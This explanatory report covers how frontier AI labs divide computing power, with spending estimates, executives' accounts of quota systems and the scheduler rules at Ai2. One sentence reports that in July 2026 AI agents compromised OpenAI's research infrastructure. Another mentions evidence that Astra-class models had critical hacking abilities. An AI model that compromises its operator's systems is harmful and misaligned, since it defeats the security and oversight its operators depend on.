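# How AI labs divide computing power among their teams, and what the division does to research

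## What compute is used for inside a lab and why it is scarce

Compute is the processing capacity that AI companies use to train, test and run their models. They usually measure it in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. They use billions of dollars' worth of compute a year, and their teams still ask for more than the labs have. Each lab therefore has to divide its compute, and the division affects which research ideas get a proper test, when products ship and how much safety research the lab does.

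Research at these labs depends unusually heavily on compute. An idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only way to find out is to run the larger test, so a team without chips cannot show that its idea works. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

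### Chips, training runs, experiments and inference

Labs do this work on accelerators, chips for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google makes its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Some labs use several types. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Nvidia, Amazon and AMD, and spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable type, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

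Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. OpenAI has roughly 1.7 million of these, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending. It worked the number out from the electric power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres.)

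A training run is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the training data. Epoch AI estimated that the run for GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI released in early 2025, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, or roughly 90 million to 400 million chip-hours.

Experiments are the smaller computations that come before the final training run. A researcher testing a new training method might train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. If the change helps, the team repeats the test at a larger size. Labs often call the trial runs just before the final run "derisking runs". An early experiment that used 64 chips for three days would take about 4,600 chip-hours and cost about $9,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges,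 GPT-4.5's final run used as many chip-hours as about 40,000 experiments of that size.

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer. Labs measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Training can involve the same kind of work. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores, so much of the training compute goes to generating the attempts.

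### Who wants the same chips

A lab can move many of its chips from one of these uses to another, which puts very different kinds of work in competition:

- The flagship model needs a large block of chips for months, and the run suffers if the lab takes some of them away halfway through.
- Exploratory research needs chips for ideas that may go into a later flagship, or nowhere.
- Safety researchers train and test models too. In July 2026, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. For more than two weeks afterwards, most of the GPU capacity in RL experiments on Astra, OpenAI's newest class of models, went to runs for testing safety and security fixes, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).
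- Product teams want their own models, for example for images and video, or smaller and cheaper versions of the flagship.
- Paying customers need inference at the moment they ask for it, and they may leave if the service is slow.
- Since 2026, the lab's own staff have become heavy users of inference as well, through AI agents that write code and run experiments for them.

### How the spending divides

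The most detailed public estimate of a single lab's compute spending is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which is about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion for inference. It draws on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research compute", with a note that the company was spreading the research cost over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

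Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and by a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give a cost of about $400 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the early "o-series" reasoning models, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted that into a cost. It concluded that the final runs of released models used only a minor part of OpenAI's R&D compute, and that most went to experiments and unreleased models.

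This conclusion is more reliable than the estimates behind it. If we take the highest value in every range, GPT-4.5 cost about $1.2 billion. The high estimates for all the other models add up to about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, which H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do for less than $500 million, even at $3 an hour. The total would then be $1.7 billion, a third of the R&D bill. If Epoch AI was wrong to double the research figure, the bill would fall to $4 billion, and the final runs would still account for less than half of it. None of the totals is exact, because the documents included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. The inference figure also leaves out what Microsoft presumably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

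Epoch AI made a similar comparison for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents both companies published when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's own projections. It counted the reported training costs of $4.1 billion as R&D compute. It estimated inference costs at $2.7 billion by taking a reported gross margin of 40 percent and assuming that the other 60 percent of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue went on serving customers.

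| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic published newer and firmer numbers on October 26, 2026, in its S-1, the prospectus that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of this went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. The customers' share did not rise, which is a little surprising because Anthropic's revenue in those six months was more than three times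 its revenue in all of 2025. However, the apparent fall from 40 percent could be partly an accounting difference, since the categories may not match Epoch AI's.

Kaplan's December piece contains a hint that final training runs are a small expense at Anthropic too. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under the same assumptions as above, a run of that size on H100s would cost at most about $200 million.

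All of these figures are company totals. A lab that gave safety research a fifth of its R&D compute could report the same total as one that gave it a hundredth, and neither total would show which teams had asked for more or why they had not got it. For Google and Meta, outsiders cannot even tell how much of the company's compute goes to its AI lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other AI products and does not publish the split.

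### Researchers' own agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. At the start of 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

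The 3.1 figure measures machine time and is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents did. OpenAI added up the hours that agents spent running and divided by eight, so the figure amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained. Agents running at the same time all count, including those started by other agents. Even among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

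The dollar amounts are at API prices, meaning what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described OpenAI's chart of the median as rising from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

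In a lab that rations compute, quotas on how much a team may use in a given period used to apply mainly to chips for experiments. Agents give the lab tokens to ration as well. An experiment occupies a block of chips for days, so someone can approve or refuse it in advance. Token use accumulates in small amounts throughout the day, and the 90th-percentile researcher uses more than ten times as much as the median one. A uniform cap could therefore leave most people unaffected and stop the heaviest users by mid-morning. OpenAI published its researchers' usage but not any limits on it, so it is unclear whether a cap already lowers these figures.

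Giving researchers more tokens also tends to increase the demand for chips, because agents that write code faster give them more experiments to run. A researcher with plenty of tokens but few chips would have to wait to run the finished code. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI noted that the number rose as agents were adopted, but that its available compute also grew a lot over the same period, so agents may not explain the whole increase. It described compute as a "gating factor" for progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

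### Why a lab cannot simply buy more

The labs are rapidly buying more compute. According to a calculation in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt requires about $38 billion up front. In April 2026, the largest cloud companies were on track for nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even this would not buy enough computing power to meet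 demand. Some of the money pays for leases and power contracts that only bring capacity later. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but usage has grown faster than the cost has fallen.

A lab that needs chips next month is in a weak position. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the market for compute is "intensely competitive", and Forlini pointed out that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build competing AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Labs can get extra capacity at short notice, but it is more expensive. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Most capacity comes through long contracts. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, and some run until 2045.

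In any given quarter, a lab has roughly the compute it signed up for months or years earlier, plus whatever it can afford at the last minute, so giving more to one team mostly means giving less to the others.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that labs have work waiting for any GPUs that become free. On August 7, 2026, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine work on that class of models to higher-security environments. Within a week, Astra-class work had lost 59.2 percent of its GPUs in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. Other classes of models gained 17.2 percent, equal to about 85 percent of the freed capacity. (Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had held about a quarter of the total.) Such quick reuse is what one would expect at a lab where teams are waiting for compute, but the data cover only one week and one type of training,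 and OpenAI said only that the pattern was "consistent with substitution".

### What else the chips could be doing

Using a chip for one job means giving up its next best use, and economists call the value of that use the opportunity cost. At most labs this cost is hard to see because no one is charged for running an experiment. It has become very visible at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the chatbot Grok, because the company rents much of its computing power to competitors.

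When SpaceX leaves a chip idle or uses it for a careless experiment, it gives up rent it could charge another company. Anthropic will pay SpaceX around $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity on order arrives in December 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*). Google's rent is $920 million a month, according to a SpaceX regulatory filing cited in Kowalski (2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk told staff that the money each chip brings in matters more than its benchmark scores, according to a New York Times report summarised in Faisal (2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). He also warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence and sidelined internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine (Udinmwen, 2026, *Sell compute because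 we can't compete*).

Problems at Colossus 1, one of the sites that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, complicate the example. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg reporting that engineers who tried to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres ran into network delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX then rented out the site for $1.25 billion a month. Because of these problems, the work on Grok that SpaceX gave up was worth less than the number of chips would suggest. The rent is also not guaranteed, since Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027.

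Labs that do not rent out chips face the same trade-off, because they could use the chips to serve customers instead of doing research. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, based on quarterly revenues listed by Sacra, and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve its customers. That is more than $5 of revenue for each dollar spent on that compute. An additional chip might earn less, because it brings in revenue only if customers are waiting for it. If they are, giving the chip to a research team means giving up money now for a result that may arrive in a year or never. That result has no market price, so executives and research managers have to judge what it is worth.

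## How executives and researchers say quotas are set

Some of the people who decide how labs divide compute have described how they do it, in podcasts, press interviews and company statements. The labs do not seem to publish their rules, so these accounts are the main source. They cover four systems in enough detail to compare: OpenAI's, the internal market at Google Brain, the central system that followed it at Google DeepMind, and open access at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab.

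Executives mostly describe how the process should work. Their accounts are good evidence of who decides and how often, but weaker evidence of what happens to any particular request. Former employees fill some of the gaps, though several left partly because they wanted more chips.

### OpenAI: three layers and a spreadsheet

In 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company allocated compute at three levels. Top executives, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the product side, split it between research and products. Research leaders then divided the research share among projects, and a small team reassigned the chips as needs changed.

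The middle layer is the best documented. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki review a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months. They try to understand each project as well as they can, then rank them all. They use the ranking to guide how they allocate compute and to communicate priorities to the roughly 500 people in research. Chen wants those people to see the priorities in where the chips go as well as hear about them. He said the hardest decisions concern projects that OpenAI "just can't fund right now".

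Spending half an hour on each of the 300 projects would take the two reviewers 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, in a cycle that lasts only four to eight weeks. They presumably rely on what managers and the teams themselves tell them, and those people want chips. Chen's interviewer compared the process to a newspaper's front-page meeting, where everyone argues that their own story matters most, and asked how he avoids being talked into things. Chen said he keeps the core research roadmap in view and is clear about which kinds of results would advance it.

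He did not explain how a project's rank determines how many chips it gets. The list seems to include both flagship models and small experiments, so a project near the bottom could easily need more chips than one near the top.

Chen also said that exploring new ideas takes more of OpenAI's compute than training the final models, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. But he did not define exploration, and he had a reason to stress it. The interview opened with Meta's attempts to hire his staff, and researchers like to work at a lab that spends heavily on new ideas.

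### Asking OpenAI for more

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that researchers could request "flex" compute between budget meetings. Flex compute is GPU capacity beyond a team's budget, usually for a new project. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed decisions on these requests to at least one team, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make them.

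This description comes from about six anonymous people who knew the work of Superalignment, a safety team whose flex requests OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. A team whose requests were usually granted might have described the procedure more favorably, but there is less reason to doubt that the procedure existed. The ranking Chen described a year and a half later may have replaced the quarterly budget, or may feed into it.

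Staff also try to get GPUs outside the official process, according to Chen, who is in charge of it. When his interviewer said he pictured people doing everything in their power to get GPUs, Chen replied that this was true and that staff are "very creative" in trying to make "backroom deals". Executives usually leave out this sort of detail, though Chen did not say how often the deals work.

By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach somewhat. Chen told the Latent Space podcast (*OpenAI's Research Playbook*, 2026) that it was trying to be "more directive". Leaders now give large blocks of compute to a few big bets, perhaps three to five from each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can spend on projects they believe in or use to adjust the leaders' allocations. Chen named three areas of research: pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge; reinforcement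 learning; and alignment and post-training. If each area is one organisation, the leaders are choosing about nine to fifteen bets.

That number is far easier to examine closely than 300, although Chen did not say that the full ranking had stopped. A researcher with a small idea outside the main bets can also now try to persuade a manager who has a pool of compute to allocate. Chen said these managers are often the people who did the best research in the past, so they should at least be able to follow the argument.

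Researchers can also change the roadmap. Chen said that leaders like to be shown they are wrong, and that many ideas that no leader was promoting became core parts of the plan after a researcher brought "cold hard evidence". Producing that evidence usually takes compute, however. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also had powerful backers. Chen recalled that colleagues asked why the company should invest in something new when its existing methods worked well. He credited the conviction of Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, among others, and said that persuading the whole company took a lot of steering.

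### When products took chips from research

Executives can change the total compute available for research at short notice. In March 2025, OpenAI launched an image generator that became so popular that the company lacked the compute to keep it running. Executives took "a bunch of compute from research" and used it to serve customers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes a company video in which Brockman called the decisions very painful and said they amounted to "sacrificing the future for the present".

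OpenAI made the video to argue that it needs more compute, and the story supports that argument. Gizmodo read it partly as a defence of the company's spending on data centres and partly as an excuse for falling behind Google. Brockman did not say how many chips were moved, how long research went without them or which projects lost them. But the transfer itself is easy to believe, since a company can count waiting customers more easily than it can measure what it loses by delaying an experiment.

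OpenAI's leadership has since changed. Simo went on medical leave in the spring of 2026 and stepped down in July. Brockman took over product when the leave began, then almost all of the commercial side, and now answers only to Altman, according to reporting by The Verge summarised in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Brockman, who described the 2025 transfer as a sacrifice of the future, now runs the products that benefited from it. OpenAI has not announced who now sets the split between research and products, but Altman and Brockman are the obvious candidates.

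The shortage has not eased. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in 2026, Brockman said that compute had been scarce inside the company for many years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much of it they get. He said allocation causes "the most intense internal conversations we have" (Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

### Google Brain: buying chips with credits

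Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs until 2023, left most of these decisions to its researchers. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand. Former Google researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie described the market in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished in May 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, gave a similar account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He said everyone had basically one credit and people could pool them, and he compared the system to a universal basic income.

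An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have one credit each and the lab has 10,000 chips:

- If everyone spends their credit at the same time, each credit buys 10 chips.
- If half of them are asleep or on holiday, each credit buys 20.
- A researcher who needs 200 chips at a busy time must find 19 colleagues who will lend their credits.
- A researcher who needs half of the lab's chips must find 499.

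Researchers could run small experiments without waiting for approval. To get more computing power, they asked colleagues. Goldie recalled that people used their teammates' credits while the teammates slept or took holidays, and called this a powerful way to bond.

David Luan argues that Google lost the lead in language models because of the market. Luan led engineering at OpenAI, then co-led Google Brain and led its work on large language models. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said a research leader's job is like managing a portfolio. The leader persuades talented people to gather around a few good ideas, moves resources towards the ones that work and closes down the rest. Nobody could do this at Brain, because anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to talk 19 or 20 colleagues out of doing their own work. Meanwhile OpenAI made large, focused bets and trained GPT-3,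 the biggest language model of its time, before Google built an equivalent. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

The mechanism he describes is plausible. Each colleague who lends a credit gives up an experiment for a small part in someone else's project, and so has reason to hope that others will lend theirs instead. This matters much more for a job that needs 500 credits than for one that needs 20. A Brain researcher apparently had no way to borrow against a future breakthrough, as a startup with a promising idea can borrow against future profits.

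But the evidence that the market was decisive is weaker. Luan was still at OpenAI when it was scaling up GPT-3, and he later spent a year at Google, where he worked out what had gone wrong there. He also has a stake in the explanation, because it credits OpenAI's win to the focused style of research that he says he spent a lot of time promoting.

When Latent Space put Luan's view to Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's AI work, Dean said he "would somewhat agree" and described a one-page memo in which he had told colleagues that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". But the split he described was mostly between organisations. Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind were each building large models, which divided Google's best people as well as its chips. Abolishing the credits at Brain would not have fixed that. Dean proposed a single effort to train one model that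 could handle text, images and more, and this effort became Gemini.

Google was also slow for reasons unrelated to chips. Dean told Patel that Google employees were chatting with an internal chatbot called Meena before ChatGPT came out. The company worried about its factual errors and offensive answers, and did not appreciate how useful it could be for tasks other than search. Those worries better explain why Google was late to release a chatbot than why it did not build a model like GPT-3, but they mean the credit market was probably not the only cause of the delay.

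Shazeer, to whom Luan would have given half the chips, remembers the market fondly. He said Brain was good at encouraging people to admit that an idea was not working and try something else. This seems to be because researchers kept the same credit whatever their last experiment had shown, so they lost no chips by admitting failure.

### Google DeepMind: decisions from above

In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, a London lab with a more top-down structure, to catch up in the AI race. The merged lab, Google DeepMind, kept more of DeepMind's approach. Shazeer says Gemini has been "mostly top-down".

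Before Google's AI lab receives any chips, the company has to decide how to divide them among its cloud business, which sells access to TPUs, its search business and its researchers. Google said in a statement to Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for putting compute towards its most important priorities, which balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, has said that company leaders focus on making sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build frontier models. Google did not say in its statement who allocates the compute or how often the allocation is reviewed.

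Gemini gets priority for compute within the lab, so other researchers' quotas aren't guaranteed. Dai said that Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that it gets tight when the company is training large models. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some other research projects for about three months, which caused some people to drop their work.

A team that wants more compute has to convince people higher up, possibly many of them. Goldie, who left to found a startup, said she no longer has to "ask like 10 layers above me for permission". She may have been exaggerating, but her remark suggests that large requests went far up the management chain. Threatening to leave could also help, since Google offered Goldie more compute to stay.

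Shazeer described the same system from the allocator's side. A lead hears from hundreds of groups, and each says that its work is going well and that it should get more chips. He saw real benefits in central control, because people collaborate more and five groups are less likely to build the same thing. But central control gives people less reason to say that a project is failing. He expected Google to combine the two approaches, with some compute assigned from the top and some from the bottom.

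Google's more recent moves seem to be in the other direction. Sources told Reuters that co-founder Sergey Brin urged the lab to move faster at a town hall in April 2026, and that in recent months he has pressed key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini (*Race to regain AI model supremacy*, The Business Times, 2026). On August 5 Demis Hassabis moved from running the lab to chairing it, with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. The next day staff learned that some teams were moving from the lab to the main company. Dean was also leaving to launch a startup.

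Google has not said that any of this changes how it allocates compute. Its leaders want everyone working on Gemini, so they will probably not set aside more compute for unrelated ideas, though this is a guess based on their stated priorities. For the teams that moved, the more immediate issue may be whether they still use the lab's chips or now compete with the rest of Google for compute.

### DeepSeek: chips without approval

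DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the loosest of the four systems. In a July 2024 interview, he claimed that staff could use the company's chips without asking for approval. By his account, researchers could start testing an idea without a budget meeting or paying for computing time.

Liang gave the example of a young researcher who had studied how the attention mechanism, a central part of language models, was evolving, and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team for the idea and spent months getting it to work, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The result, multi-head latent attention, cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of what the usual design needed. So the company let individuals take the first step, but did concentrate people on a project once it looked promising.

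Open access was also easier for DeepSeek than it would be for OpenAI. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged owning 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and one outside analyst guessed that it had more than 50,000 newer ones. Its research team had slightly more than 100 people in early 2026, according to labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a second-hand summary of a report on the company. If the team was about that size in 2024, even 10,000 chips would have been nearly 100 per researcher, enough for everyone to run a 64-chip experiment at the same time when no large run was in progress. At that point DeepSeek was also concentrating on research and had no consumer applications, so fewer customers were competing for the chips.

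It is unclear whether the policy has survived. DeepSeek's chatbot became a worldwide hit in January 2025 and has been downloaded around 173 million times, so the company now has many more users to serve. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Liang told staff that they have no performance targets, that assigned work should take up no more than half of their time, and that they can do whatever they want with the rest. The philosophy is similar, but a researcher with free time may still have no free GPUs. According to Labindex, Liang also thinks tired people make decisions that waste "precious GPU resources", so he evidently does not regard chips as plentiful.

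Liang may not need formal quotas to keep control. According to labindex, the research team has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and he attends every team's meetings. He can see what people are running and object in person. Someone who has to explain an experiment to the founder that week may hesitate to start a wasteful one.

### Speed, concentration and openness

The four systems differ in how quickly a team can get chips, how well the lab can assign many chips to one project, and how easily an ordinary researcher can try an idea that nobody senior has endorsed.

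| System | Speed | Ability to concentrate chips | Openness to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Reviews every one to two months as of late 2025; executives can move chips sooner | High: large blocks for a few bets | Moderate: depends on managers with flexible pools |
| Google Brain, before 2023 | Immediate for small jobs, slow for large ones | Low: colleagues must agree to give up their credits | High for small experiments |
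| Google DeepMind | No published timetable | High: Gemini has priority | Limited: the individual pool tightens during large runs |
| DeepSeek, as described in 2024 | Immediate | Probably good, because the lab is small and does few things | Very high, according to its founder |

While a large training run lasts, a researcher with a new idea cannot use its chips. To support both large runs and new ideas, a lab must have spare capacity or be willing to interrupt someone's work. DeepSeek may have had spare capacity for a while. Google interrupted its smaller projects in 2024 to make room for its large one.

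Central control can be fast when executives have already decided that something is urgent. OpenAI moved GPUs from Astra-class models to other work within a week in August 2026, and its 2025 transfer to image generation was also an emergency measure. A team that still has to persuade executives that its need is urgent can wait much longer, and Brain's market was faster for anyone who needed only a few chips.

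A lab's size probably matters as much as its rules. A founder can follow the work of 100 researchers by going to their meetings, but Chen and Pachocki need a spreadsheet for 500 people, and a Gemini lead hears from hundreds of groups. If DeepSeek grew to OpenAI's size, it might well adopt a ranking too.

Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have given comparable accounts. Anthropic's prospectus gives company-wide totals, which are compatible with any of these four systems.

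OpenAI's changes in 2026 and Shazeer's hopes for Google suggest a similar compromise, in which leaders assign most of the compute and leave the rest unassigned. At OpenAI, managers control the unassigned part, so a researcher whose manager dislikes an idea may have no other way to get compute for it. At Google, individual researchers control it, so they depend less on a manager's opinion but can lose their chips whenever a large Gemini run begins.

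## What the records of shared clusters show

After managers have decided how much compute each team may use, a program called a scheduler applies the decision to every job. It keeps a list of waiting jobs, starts them when chips become free and sometimes stops one to make room for another. It also logs what people ask for and what they run. The logs can reveal behaviour that executives leave out of interviews, including the small tricks people use to get more chips than the rules intend.

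Three organisations published detailed accounts in 2026: the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab that releases open models; Runway, which makes video generation models; and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published anything similar. Ai2 and Runway are much smaller than those labs, and Alibaba's cluster serves shoppers and advertisers as well as AI developers, so some of the findings may not apply to a frontier lab. For example, people at any organisation have a reason to exaggerate a job's priority if they lose nothing by it, but a frontier lab may have changed that years ago.

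### How a scheduler enforces a quota

The simplest scheduler runs jobs in the order they arrive. One researcher who submits 500 jobs on Monday morning can then hold up everybody else for days. Research clusters therefore usually combine several other rules:

- Priority queues sort jobs by a label, such as high or low, and the high ones start first.
- A guaranteed quota is a number of chips that a team can always have. When the team does not need them all, others may borrow the rest.
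- Preemption stops a borrower's job when the owner wants the chips back.
- Fair share moves a team down the queue if it has recently used more than its assigned portion.

Preemption wastes some work. A long job periodically saves its state, called a checkpoint, and after an interruption it restarts from the last one. Stopping a job on 64 chips 30 minutes after its last checkpoint therefore loses 32 chip-hours of work. Some clusters limit this waste by protecting new jobs for a while. Lockwood, in *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, describes a policy that makes jobs eligible for preemption after two hours, which lets large jobs start without operators first having to empty a big part of the cluster.

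Fair share needs a formula. The classic one comes from Slurm, an open-source scheduler that is common in universities and AI labs:

F = 2^(−U/S)

U is the team's share of recent use, and S is the share that managers assigned to it. A higher F puts the team's next job nearer the front of the queue. A team that has used nothing recently has an F of 1, and a team that has used exactly its assigned share has an F of 0.5.

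Suppose one team has a right to half the cluster (S = 0.5) and has recently used a quarter of it (U = 0.25). Its F is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Another team has a right to a fifth (S = 0.2) but has used two fifths (U = 0.4), so its F is 2^(−2), or 0.25. The first team's job runs next, unless the cluster also weighs other factors, such as how long a job has been waiting.

The operators have to choose what counts as recent use. On Triton, a university cluster in Finland, past use loses half its weight every 14 days, according to Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters*. A chip-hour from four weeks ago therefore counts a quarter as much as one from today. Someone who fills an empty cluster does no harm at the time but gets a lower place in the queue afterwards.

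Nvidia describes how scheduling based only on current use can let Team A run job after job while Team B, with the same priority and entitlement, waits indefinitely. When Team A's job ends, neither team is using any borrowed chips, so they are tied, and the tie-breaking rule may favour Team A every time. Nvidia's solution is to lower a team's claim on borrowed chips according to how much it has used over the past days and weeks, while leaving guaranteed quotas unchanged.

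Both inputs to the formula affect how many chips a team gets, but only U comes from the logs. People decide S.

### Idle jobs and inflated priorities at Ai2

Ai2's account is the most useful of the three because its engineers describe their own failures. The institute's roughly 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs in clusters of 88 to 1,024. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (Ai2, October 2026) reports that at any moment they have requested two to three times as many GPUs as the institute has. Some of the jobs may turn out to be unnecessary, since researchers who expect a long wait have good reason to submit a job before they are sure they need it.

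Ai2 used to run a priority scheduler that let researchers protect a job from preemption. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once, but unprotected jobs could go over the limit whenever GPUs were idle. The rules did not penalize a team for holding GPUs or for calling a job urgent.

Some researchers began "squatting", which meant starting jobs that did nothing, leaving them on GPUs and connecting to them when they had something to test. They did this because debugging jobs took too long to start. One in ten waited about two hours or more, according to Park (2026), in *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례*, a Korean summary of Ai2's report. Debugging usually means changing a line or two, running the program for a minute to see if it still crashes, and trying again, so several two-hour waits can use up a day.

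So squatting made sense for the person doing it, but it lengthened the queue for everyone else, which gave them more reason to squat too. Ai2 says it observed "instances" of squatting, so the practice may not have been widespread.

The evidence on priorities is much stronger because it covers every job. Eventually 100 percent of the jobs that ran were labeled HIGH, and jobs with lower labels got no GPU time. It would be a bit unfair to call all of this lying, because once most people mark their jobs HIGH, a job honestly marked LOW will never run. If some people exaggerate, the rest have to follow, and the scheduler can then no longer use the label to rank jobs.

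Letting job owners refuse preemption also created work for engineers. Protected jobs kept running on machines that needed repair, and nobody could remove them without the owner's agreement, so Ai2's on-call engineers spent most of their ticket response time negotiating orderly shutdowns.

Ai2 admits that it was slow to find the cause. It first tried to control more tightly how people set priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs. Those teams now had a reason to use their GPUs well, but research needs computing power in bursts, so one team's GPUs could sit idle between experiments while another team waited for GPUs.

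### Replacing priorities with time budgets

Ai2's new system gives each project a share of GPU time instead of a fixed set of GPUs. The engineers reasoned that nobody can forecast when a team will need GPUs, because that depends on how its experiments turn out. But leaders can decide in advance how much each line of research matters. Ai2 compares them to investors, who fund each effort according to its likely impact.

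The budgets follow the organisation chart. In Ai2's illustration, Program A receives 70 percent of the cluster and its manager gives half of that to Project A1, so A1 is entitled to 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent of the total. The number of jobs other projects have in the queue does not change this entitlement. Under this system, called hierarchical fair share, the scheduler compares use with entitlement in the same way at each level, first among programs and then among the projects inside each one.

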